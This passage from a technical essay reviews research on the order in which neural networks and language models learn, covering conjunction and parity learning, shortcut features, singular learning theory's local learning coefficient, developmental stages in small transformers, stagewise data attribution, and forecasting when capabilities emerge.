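All of this assumes that each input is positive half the time. Suppose x1 and x2 are each positive 75% of the time, so that their average is 1/2. We can write x1 as 1/2 + u1 and x2 as 1/2 + u2, where u1 and u2 average zero. Then:

x1x2 = 1/4 + u1/2 + u2/2 + u1u2

The product now has single-variable terms. It is positive 75% of the time when x1 is positive, but only 25% of the time when x1 is negative. The leap falls from 2 to 1, although the logical form hasn't changed.

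Abbe and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that parities of any length become staircases on such data. They expect networks to learn parities that aren't too long, but they don't give a full proof. In another experiment, they used inputs that were positive 75% of the time and subtracted the average from each input before multiplying, which removes the single-variable terms. As expected, the network failed to learn a lone product of seven such inputs but learned the corresponding staircase. The bias therefore helps only if it gives the function some single-variable terms.

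The next table applies the same algebra to AND and XOR for different frequencies. It shows how much of the variation in each answer a model could explain by adding up separate effects of the two features:

| How often each feature is present | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 78% |
| 1% | 2% | 98% |

When features are rare, the usual ranking reverses and XOR becomes easier to learn than AND. Two rare features seldom occur together, so XOR is nearly the same as "at least one of them", which a network can learn one feature at a time. Learning AND depends almost entirely on the few examples with both features. Each feature alone always gives some signal for AND, since every red square is red, for example, but that signal can be very weak.

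Rare features are probably more realistic for language, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. Truth under negation is a similarly lopsided XOR if most sentences are affirmative.

A network can be highly accurate without having learned a conjunction. If two features each appear independently in 1% of examples, a network that computes "at least one" instead of XOR is wrong on only one example in 10,000. A network that always answers "no" does equally well on AND. To find out when a network learned either conjunction, researchers need to test it on examples that contain both features.

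### A shortcut can hold back XOR

A single-variable signal helps when it comes from one of the conjunction's own variables, but it can hinder learning when it comes from another variable. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a network trained on data where the label is the XOR of two inputs and a third input agrees with the label in most training examples. The third input is a shortcut because it predicts the label fairly well without giving any information about which other inputs matter.

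The network provably learns the shortcut before XOR if the share of exceptions to the shortcut shrinks faster than 1 ÷ log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. By the time the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the exceptions. Its average accuracy is therefore high even though it relies completely on the shortcut.

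The proof covers ordinary training of both layers at once, with new examples in every batch. At first, the shortcut and the XOR signal both grow exponentially, but the shortcut's initial push is larger by a factor of about the square root of d. Later, the network gets most examples right by a wide margin, so they contribute little to the gradient. This slows the shortcut's growth and suppresses the XOR signal even more.

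The suppression need not last. In simulations with more exceptions, some units began to compute XOR after a few hundred steps. Others continued to compute the shortcut, so the network ended up with both. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give an idealised calculation for one unit that has already learned the shortcut. If λ is the share of exceptions, the XOR signal initially grows at a rate of:

2λ(1 − λ) × ln[(1 − λ) ÷ λ]

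The rate is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. So the conjunction should eventually appear, but how soon depends heavily on how often training examples contradict the shortcut. The paper doesn't prove this for a whole network.

### Differences between architectures

The theory mostly concerns fully connected networks, and transformers can behave differently. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained both on random bit strings in which about half the bits determined a parity. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures reliably learned the parity of strings of up to 16 bits, although there are 65,536 possible strings of that length. With 80,000 examples, the limit for the fully connected network rose to 22 bits.

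The transformer performed worse with more examples when the number of training steps stayed at 10,000. With new examples in every batch, it failed on strings longer than 10 bits. On 18-bit strings with 80,000 examples, its accuracy was at chance even on the training data. Training it for 100,000 steps raised its accuracy to 100% on both training and test data, so the problem was slow learning. Paren suggests that more varied data make the useful part of each gradient harder to distinguish from noise, but does not test this.

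Repetition therefore affects when a network learns a conjunction. Language models see much of their pretraining text only a few times, which is closer to the condition in which the transformer learned slowly, though text has far more structure than random bits.

Shortcuts were also a greater problem for the transformer. In another experiment, five simple features each agreed with the label 60% of the time, and one parity always agreed with it. When training used new examples throughout, the fully connected network improved, while the transformer often failed to learn the parity when it was long. But random errors in the labels were less of a problem for the transformer. It had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network and different training settings, so architecture may not explain all of the differences.

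### ANDs in a network that has learned nothing

A researcher can find a conjunction in a network that has never been trained. Suppose a and b are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Four units receive the two inputs with weights of +1 or −1, and each applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

| Features present | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | ReLU(−a − b) |
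|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and halving the result gives exactly a AND b. Adding the middle two columns gives XOR. The weights cover every combination of signs, so choosing them required no training.

A wide layer with random weights contains many units of each type for every pair of inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that such a layer almost always represents the AND of every pair, provided only a few inputs are active at a time. With 1,000 inputs, that is 499,500 ANDs. Adding up the units where both inputs in a pair have weights of the same sign, and subtracting the rest, gives the AND of that pair. The contributions of other active inputs roughly cancel when there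 are enough units. For a fixed margin of error, the required number of units grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs.

Hänni and colleagues show that the read-out value is close to 0 or 1 for every permitted input, so a later layer could use it. This is a stronger result than showing that a probe can separate the two cases, because a probe can succeed with a margin too small for the next layer to combine the result with anything else. The theorem concerns very wide layers and clean binary features, and it doesn't give the size of the effect in a real language model.

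Still, a probe might give a conjunction an emergence time of zero even though the network has neither built nor used it. Probing the untrained network, the usual baseline, would reveal this, but it wouldn't show when the network starts to rely on the conjunction.

Changes in the weights are better evidence that training has built a conjunction. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas, such as a list of ANDs of which at least one must be true. When two inputs belonged to the same AND, their weights came to share a pattern of signs across a group of units. These patterns formed gradually during training and were much more common than chance would predict. Most of the networks had only one hidden layer, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a large model.

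Researchers can also test for the conjunction in the network's output, f:

interaction = f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

The interaction is 1 for AND, −2 for XOR and 0 if the effects of the two features just add together. It is four times the coefficient of x1x2, so it is the same kind of quantity that Abbe and colleagues tracked in their 2021 experiments.

In a language model, the result depends on whether f is a probability or a log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of some token are −6 with neither feature, −3 with only one and 0 with both. Each feature adds 3 to the log-odds, so the interaction in log-odds is zero. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 50%, which give an interaction of 0.41, so the model would appear to have learned an AND.

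## What do abrupt stages in training reveal about the order?

Abrupt stages can show when a network reorganises. In small language models, they follow an order also found with other methods: pairs of tokens first, then longer strings, then patterns copied from earlier in the text. They are much less useful for identifying which concept formed at each stage. What forms early also may not last.

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structures form inside a network as it trains. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) contrasts it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a finished model. Much of the work on stages draws on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings give the same predictions.

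### Fit against effective complexity

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is (u + v)². Raising u by 0.3 and lowering v by 0.3 leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine only their sum.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ:

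| Loss | λ | Volume left when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 50% |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 71% |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | 84% |

Steepness doesn't affect the coefficient λ, since 100u² + 100v² has a λ of 1, just as u² + v² does. The coefficient is an effective count of weights, in which each ordinary constrained direction counts as one half.

The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities with each example. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights is proportional to e^(−F). F is the region's free energy:

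F ≈ n × L + λ × ln n

L is the average loss of the best solution in the region, and the formula leaves out some smaller terms. The learner favours the region with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 40:

| Examples | F, simple solution | F, complex solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 766 | Simple |
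| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,268 | Simple |
| 31,000 | 15,603 | 15,604 | Nearly tied |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,461 | Complex |

The complex solution lowers the loss by 0.01 per example, so its total advantage in fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. The switch is abrupt, with the probability of the complex solution rising from about 1% to about 99% between 30,500 and 31,500 examples. If the complex solution lowered the loss by only 0.005 per example, the switch would come at about 67,000 examples, so a structure that helps less with prediction should form later.

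If two solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and the learner increasingly favours the simpler one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and later starts to generalise. In its experiments, the coefficient tracked when generalisation began.

Real training differs from this ideal because gradient descent moves a single set of weights. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to stages in ordinary training is still a conjecture. The tipping point in the table is therefore an analogy for what happens in a language model and can't be used to calculate a training step.

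### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a typical transformer, so researchers estimate it at each checkpoint by sampling nearby weights. They start from the checkpoint and take many small steps. Each step combines gradient descent with random noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

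The constant nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If nβ is 20 and the sampled weights have an average loss 0.5 higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is 10. When many changes to the weights don't affect the predictions, the sampled weights tend to have a low loss, so the estimate is low.

Researchers take a rise in the estimate to mean that the network is becoming more complex, and a fall to mean that it is becoming simpler. They treat a plateau, where the curve briefly levels off, as the boundary between two stages.

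### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The plateaus divided its training into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common strings of three and four tokens, and starts to use word position |
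| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | None identified |

An attention head is a unit that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

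Training runs with other random starting weights gave similar stages, and the progression from pairs to longer strings matches Chang and colleagues' n-gram results. The coefficient located the boundaries without a list of skills to test, but the researchers then searched for changes that coincided with each stage. With enough measures, one could probably find a change in any interval, so I would treat a boundary as a good place to look, not as evidence that the model learned a particular concept there. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

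The stages also don't show when a structure starts to form. The heads that later made up the induction mechanism began to work together in LM2, before Hoogland and colleagues could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

The local learning coefficient fell during LM3. The theory of modes doesn't explain the fall, because deep linear networks only become more complex as they learn. The example of the simple and complex solutions doesn't explain it either, and Hoogland and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

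They saw the coefficient fall for longer periods in a small transformer trained on in-context linear regression. Each sequence lists pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the next output. The model first learned the best prediction that ignores the pairs, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. The coefficient then fell for much of the remaining training, while the model kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on unusually large inputs.

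### Individual attention heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimates the coefficient for one head at a time, by varying only that head's weights, in the same kind of two-layer model. The heads' curves looked alike at first and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many strings had high values, while heads that followed a simple procedure, such as induction, had low ones.

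Changing the text used in the estimate revealed further specialisation. Two induction heads had nearly the same value on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. The examples that depended most on that head contained more punctuation and special characters.

The result most relevant to the order of learning is about nested brackets, a simple part-whole hierarchy. Until about the end of LM3, heads in both layers memorised simple strings independently. First-layer heads then lost some of those strings and began to pass information to second-layer heads, including one that closes brackets. By the end of training, this head relied on the first layer for nested brackets but hardly at all for unnested ones. The model therefore seems to have handled nesting by reusing parts that had first developed for something simpler.

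The estimator assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

Larger models pose a more serious problem. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used interventions to find the parts of Pythia-1B that match closing brackets to opening ones, then compared these parts with the shape of the loss at all 154 checkpoints. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the loss near the checkpoint. Pulling the samples toward the checkpoint strongly enough to prevent this made the result depend only on the pull. The researchers instead limited the samples to weights that preserved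 the predictions.

With this fix, changes in a component's curvature (how steeply the loss rises when its weights change) tracked changes in how much the model depended on that component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, since comparing each component's curvature with the typical component's effect gave almost the same correlation, 0.50.

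A measure closer to the coefficient, which counts constrained directions, was more specific to each component, but it barely correlated (0.09) with the growth of the components that matched brackets. These components were growing stronger along directions that the data already constrained, so the count hardly changed. A concept could become much more important to a model in this way without a visible stage.

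Ji and colleagues also found that two parts of the same skill can develop very differently. With two types of bracket, a probe explained 86% of the variation in nesting depth before training. For the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, the share explained rose from 3% to 68% during training. The study covers one model and one artificial task, and the match between the coefficient and the components' effects was much weaker for brackets in natural text.

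### When a training example matters

If a network learns in stages, an example may help at one stage and hurt at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measure the influence of example A on example B, which is how the loss on B would change if A counted slightly more in training. They sample weights near a checkpoint, as for the coefficient, and check whether the two losses rise and fall together:

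influence of A on B = −covariance(loss on A, loss on B)

A negative value means that A helps with B.

Suppose a Bayesian learner is switching to a new solution, which currently has probability p. The switch adds this to the covariance:

p × (1 − p) × (change in loss on A) × (change in loss on B)

If the new solution lowers both losses by 0.8, the added term is 0.16 halfway through the switch but only 0.006 when p is 1% or 99%. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, and the peak is largest for examples where the two solutions differ most. If the switch lowers one loss and raises the other, the term is negative, so A hurts B.

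Lee and colleagues first tested this on a semantic hierarchy from Saxe and colleagues. A two-layer linear network learned the properties of eight items, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn the sparrow and hindered it on the pine. Once it began separating mammals from birds, the dog example hindered it on the sparrow too. The dog's harmful influence on each item peaked when the network's internal patterns for the dog and that item split apart.

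Retraining confirmed these effects. The researchers removed the dog from the training data for 100 epochs at a time, out of 10,000. Removing it hurt learning about the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped most around epoch 6,000. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier.

This is good evidence that influence can show when a network learns each level of a hierarchy. It is weaker evidence for singular learning theory, because in a linear network the changes in influence also follow from the growth of the modes.

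In Pythia-14M, a much smaller relative of the models above, opening and closing delimiters such as brackets helped each other very early in training, then began to hurt each other as the model learned to tell them apart. This resembles the dog and the sparrow, since the model seems to group the two sides of an opposition before it separates them. The pattern is less consistent for individual types of bracket. Opening and closing square brackets, for example, came to help each other later in training.

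Lee and colleagues also tested whether timing matters for induction heads. They trained copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer with the same initial parameters and data order, and gave repeated patterns four times the usual weight for 500 steps. Without this change, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight from step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. Adding the weight much earlier delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and adding it at step 2,000 had little effect on when they formed.

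Adding weight worked best when measured influence indicated that the repeated patterns were increasingly helping each other. The copies shared one random start, so the exact windows may not carry over to other runs. Still, the result suggests that the number of relevant examples a model has seen is not enough to predict when a structure forms.

### An early solution can be replaced

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case where a network learns a general method and then abandons it. They trained two-layer transformers on in-context linear regression but limited the number of hidden rules, M. A model can solve this task in two ways:

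- **Ridge regression** estimates the rule from the pairs in the sequence and works for rules that the model has never seen.
- **Memorisation** works out which of the M training rules best fits the pairs. It is more accurate on those rules but worse on new ones.

The number of rules determined what the models learned:

| Number of rules, M | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Goes straight to memorisation |
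| 16–128 | Approaches ridge regression, then moves to memorisation |
| 362 or more | Approaches ridge regression and stays there |

In the middle group, the error on new rules fell and then rose again. A researcher who tested one of these models halfway through training would conclude that it had learned a general method, which would not be true of the finished model.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the same trade-off as in the numerical example. Memorising many rules takes a more complex solution than ridge regression, so models learn ridge regression first, then switch to memorisation because it fits the training data better. Their estimates partly support this. The coefficient for memorisation rose with M and passed the one for ridge regression at around the value of M where models began to switch. But it unexpectedly stopped rising when there were more than 32 rules, perhaps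 because the models had memorised the rules only partially.

The explanation also predicts that every model should eventually switch, however many rules there are, but models with 362 or more rules never switched. They may have lacked capacity or training time, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning in a way that matters here.

It therefore also helps to record the last checkpoint at which the structure is still present, as with the categories that fade in image classifiers.

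### Transitions that a smooth loss hides

The loss of a large model usually falls smoothly, but the model may still learn individual skills abruptly. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly at a different time, their average can be a smooth curve.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate such transitions by following the loss on each example instead of the average and dividing each change in loss among different directions of movement in the weights. Examples whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction probably depend on the same skill.

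In a test on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their loss curves revealed which digit of the answer the model was predicting, but not whether it had to carry. Carrying showed up only after the loss was split by direction. Whether to carry depends on two digits jointly, so even the loss on individual examples had hidden a conjunction.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a sudden jump in accuracy or drop in loss doesn't imply that any single component changed suddenly.

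## Does the order predict when a capability appears?

The order predicts only roughly when a capability appears. Language models from different families learn simple tasks in a similar order, but two training runs of the same model can acquire a skill at very different times. Researchers have made the most successful forecasts by extrapolating from a task's own early results, or by watching for a known component that forms shortly before the skill does, rather than by using a general order of skills.

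### An implicit curriculum

The broadest study of the order comes from Liu and colleagues, whose 91 tasks came up earlier because the agreement between models depended on the threshold. They propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", which nobody designed. The hypothesis makes three claims:

1. A model learns the parts of a task no later than the whole task.
2. Different models learn tasks in a similar order.
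3. Tasks with similar representations inside a model have similar learning curves.

Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple. They include copying a string, forming plurals, translating a word, naming a country's capital, arithmetic, logic and questions about short passages. The other 38 are composites, which chain two or three operations:

| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Form the "-ing" word | run | running |
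| Form the "-ing" word, then capitalise | run | RUNNING |
| Translate into Spanish | hello | hola |
| Translate into Spanish, then reverse | hello | aloh |

The main comparison covers ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: four Pythia models, three from OLMo 2, one from OLMo 3, and Amber and Crystal from the open LLM360 project. Amber's training data were mostly ordinary language, while Crystal's contained much more code. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy was above 80%.

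Copying and simple pronoun questions came first, then changing the case of letters, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Many of the harder reasoning tasks and composites came last.

### How well do the models agree?

Liu and colleagues compared the orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average of 0.81 given earlier covers a range from 0.64, between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-410M, to 0.93. They also tried other definitions of emergence on nine of the models:

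| A task counts as learned when accuracy | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Reaches 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Reaches half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| Reaches 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds because, under a relative one, a model that never gets more than 4% of answers right would count as having learned the task when it reached 2%. They suggest that models become able to do the tasks in the same order.

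That is reasonable, but fixed thresholds can inflate the agreement, because tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place. Twelve of the composites end with spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on these usually stayed at zero. If two models both failed these 12 tasks and learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, the correlation over all 91 would still be about 0.34. If they both failed the same 30 tasks, it would be about 0.69.

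So part of the 0.81 correlation probably reflects which tasks the models can learn at all, not when they learn them. Recalculating it using only tasks that both models learned would help.

### Do the parts come before the whole?

Liu and colleagues report 76 comparisons between a composite and its parts. In 54 (71%), the composite emerged no earlier than either part. It emerged before one part in 19, which they call weak inversions, and before both in 3, which they call strong inversions.

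All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, and they may result from a mismatch between the tasks. In the published examples, the simple task is to find the first letter of "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks require the first letter of a single word. The simple task could therefore be harder than the corresponding step in the composites.

The count of 54 also overstates the support for the hypothesis, because it counts ties as support, along with composites that the model never learns. The 12 reversal tasks make up almost a third of the composites, and most of them were unlikely to break the expected order.

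Some of the remaining lag follows from arithmetic. If a composite has two steps that succeed independently, its accuracy is the product of theirs. If both are equally accurate, each must reach about 89% for the composite to reach 80%, since 0.894 × 0.894 ≈ 0.80. But each step counts as learned at 80%, so the composite will emerge later even if the model has no trouble combining the steps.

| Independent steps | Accuracy each needs for 50% on the composite | Accuracy each needs for 80% on the composite |
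|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 71% | 89% |
| 3 | 79% | 93% |

This lag can be substantial. If accuracy on each part follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising from 80% to 89% takes about half as long as the rise from 50% to 80%.

The lag depends on how often the two steps fail on the same words. If they always fail on the same words, the composite reaches 80% as soon as both steps do, but if they never do, each step must reach 90% for the composite to reach 80%. The lag also nearly disappears when one step is almost perfect, as capitalising a word might be.

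A fairer test would compare accuracy on the composite with the product of the accuracies on its parts at each checkpoint. If both parts are at 90%, we should expect about 81% on the composite. A score of 40% would show that the model has trouble combining the steps, but a score of 80% would not, even if the composite reached the threshold several checkpoints after its parts. The count of inversions can't distinguish these cases.

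Combining steps probably adds some real difficulty. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that a task with several steps requires decisions that single-step tasks never do, such as what to do with an intermediate result. A model can therefore be nearly perfect at every single step and still make many errors at those decisions. The argument is about post-training, but pretraining text could have the same gap.

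### Filling in a missing learning curve

To test their third claim, Liu and colleagues tried to predict a composite's learning curve from the curves of other tasks. The first step was to build a function vector for every task. They gave a model prompts for the task, kept the ones it answered correctly, and averaged its activations at the last token before the answer. (For OLMo 2 13B, they used the outputs of selected attention heads instead.)

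They then set one composite aside and calculated how similar its vector was to each of the others:

similarity = e^(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A method called kernel ridge regression converts the similarities into weights, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

predicted accuracy at step t = w₁ × a₁(t) + w₂ × a₂(t) + …

Here a₁(t) is the accuracy on the first of the other tasks at step t, and w₁ is its weight. In a made-up example, the composite turns "run" into "RUNNING", and three other tasks have all the weight:

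| Task | Weight | Accuracy at an early step | Accuracy at a later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| child → CHILDREN | 0.6 | 40% | 80% |
| run → running | 0.3 | 70% | 90% |
| b → B | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |
| Prediction for run → RUNNING | | 54% | 85% |

The weights depend only on the vectors, so they are the same at every step. The prediction changes over time only because it uses the other tasks' accuracies at each step. The method can therefore estimate an accuracy curve that nobody measured, but it can't predict accuracy at a step that training hasn't reached.

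It also needs information about the composite itself. The vectors use only correct answers, so someone has to test the composite on a checkpoint that already gets it right at least sometimes. Liu and colleagues don't state which checkpoint supplied the vectors. If it was the final one, the predictions for early steps rely on information from the end of training. A developer partway through a run would have to use vectors from a model that might not yet get a single answer right.

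With those limits, the method works fairly well. These are averages over nine models and 26 composites, after leaving out the reversal tasks:

| Tasks used for the prediction | Average R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All other tasks | 0.75 | 11 percentage points |
| Simple tasks only | 0.69 | 24 percentage points |

For individual models, R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 when the prediction used all other tasks. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures whether they have the same shape. A prediction that is 30 points too high at every step would still have an R² of 1. For OLMo 2 13B, restricting the method to simple tasks raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86, while the error grew from 10 to 24 points. Most learning curves also rise, so even the curve of an unrelated task would often correlate with the actual curve. Repeating the prediction with shuffled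 vectors would show how much the similarities contribute.

Liu and colleagues take the larger error with simple tasks as evidence of a "composition bottleneck", something composites share that their parts lack. Arithmetic could also explain part of the error. If two parts are each at 50%, their average is 50% but their product is 25%. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't reproduce a product throughout training.

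The full set also contains tasks closely related to most of the composite tasks. One of the best predictions was for translating French into English capitals, with an R² of 0.99 and an error of 1.7 points. The other tasks included translating French into English lower case and Spanish into English capitals.

### A task with a known structure

It is hard to know whether a language model solves a composite task through its supposed parts. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on puzzles whose structure is fully known. Each puzzle has eight magic stones at the corners of a cube. A potion turns a stone into the one at the other end of an edge, and another potion reverses the change. The stones and the potions' effects change from puzzle to puzzle, so the model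 has to work them out from examples.

In one version, the model sees the effect of every single potion and has to predict the result of two to five potions in a row. Saha and colleagues split its accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = P(names one of the eight stones) × P(names a reachable stone, given the first) × P(names the right stone, given both)

For two potions, the model narrowed down the answer in this order:

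| What the model has learned | Possible answers left | Accuracy from guessing among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108 | 0.9% |
| Which stones are in this puzzle | 8 | 12.5% |
| Which stones two potions can reach | 3 | 33% |
| The effect of these two potions | 1 | 100% |

The order was the same for longer sequences, and the model learned to combine five potions about as early as it learned to combine two. If it applied the potions one at a time with independent errors, we would expect it to learn to combine five later, because five steps that are each 95% accurate are all correct only 77% of the time.

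The cube may explain the difference. Each pair of potions moves a stone back and forth along one axis, so the last potion used from each pair determines where the stone ends up on that axis. A model that learns this doesn't have to follow the steps in order. Saha and colleagues also suspect that the puzzle's shape is why they found no delay where other studies found worse performance on longer chains.

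In a harder version of the task, the model saw only the results of two to five potions in a row and had to work out the effect of a single potion. Longer sequences delayed learning. The model quickly learned to name one of the eight stones, then stayed near 12.5% accuracy for many epochs before it improved.

This comparison between combining and breaking apart is imperfect because input lengths also differed. In the second version, inputs grew from 581 tokens with two potions to 3,605 with five, while in the first they stayed at about 270. Some of the delay could therefore come from having to search a longer input. The timings also come from the fastest successful run for each of three random starts, and some training settings never reached the later stages.

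### When the expected order is wrong

A third version of the puzzle shows how a shortcut can change the order. Saha and colleagues hid all examples of one pair of potions, which splits the cube into two halves of four stones. A hidden potion always moves a stone to the other half. One might expect the model to first learn to choose the correct half, then learn to choose the correct stone within it.

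The model learned these in the opposite order. Each stone has a reward value, and neighbouring stones have predictable values, so the model could use them to find likely neighbours without knowing about the halves. The correct half is the one that doesn't contain the starting stone, but two of that stone's three neighbours are in its own half, so the model's choice of half temporarily became worse than chance. When the researchers hid the starting stone's reward value during testing, the order of the two stages reversed.

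*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports similar surprises in arithmetic. People add from the units upward and don't need the thousands digit to find the others. But when the training data for addition contained random thousands digits, a transformer failed to learn any of the lower digits. Transformers trained to compare and sort numbers learned several subskills in parallel, and these sometimes interfered with each other.

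An earlier framework, Skill-it (2023), orders skills by training results rather than by their definitions. As Liu and colleagues describe it, skill A is a prerequisite for skill B if training on data for A reduces the data needed to learn B. Developers can use these prerequisites to decide what to train on first. The framework was designed for training after pretraining. It identifies what helps a model learn a skill, but doesn't predict when the skill will appear in an ordinary training run.

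### The same skill at different times

Even if capabilities appear in a reliable order, that order isn't enough to predict when each one will appear. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten training runs of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs of each model started from different random weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt.

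Different runs of the same size of model learned this at widely different steps, and some runs of the smallest models never did. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Liu and colleagues used one run of each model, so their correlations don't show how much the order varies between runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages in different runs, although some runs differ substantially.

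Baherwani and colleagues also found that, just before a capability appeared, the models mainly lacked the right attention patterns. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, which could then do most of the task. The rest of the network was nearly ready, but this was hard to see in the model's answers because the probability of the correct token stayed very low until it jumped.

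Skills of equal difficulty may have no fixed order. In an artificial task from the same study, a transformer had to calculate 16 outputs, each the parity of three of 16 input bits. All the outputs have the same leap, so the theory doesn't predict which will be learned first. The transformer learned them in different orders and at different times when training began from different random starts. The agreement that Liu and colleagues found therefore probably depends on the tasks differing greatly in difficulty, as copying and multistep arithmetic do.

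### Forecasts from earlier checkpoints

Some recent methods predict later performance from the early part of a training run. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the accuracy curves of 144 runs. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard method that converts a model's average loss into accuracy. The standard method did worse even though the researchers gave it the true loss at the later checkpoints.

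Most of the improvement comes from using each task's own early accuracies. Averaged over the ten main benchmarks, the error was 3.6 points for the standard method, 2.1 for a version of the network given only those accuracies, and 1.8 for the full version, which also used data on how well the model predicted individual words. None of these methods uses the order in which models learn tasks.

A model's past accuracy on a task is less useful for forecasting if it is still at chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses measures that change earlier, such as how often the next token in an expert's solution is among the model's top five guesses. A model may get better at predicting these tokens before it can produce a solution itself.

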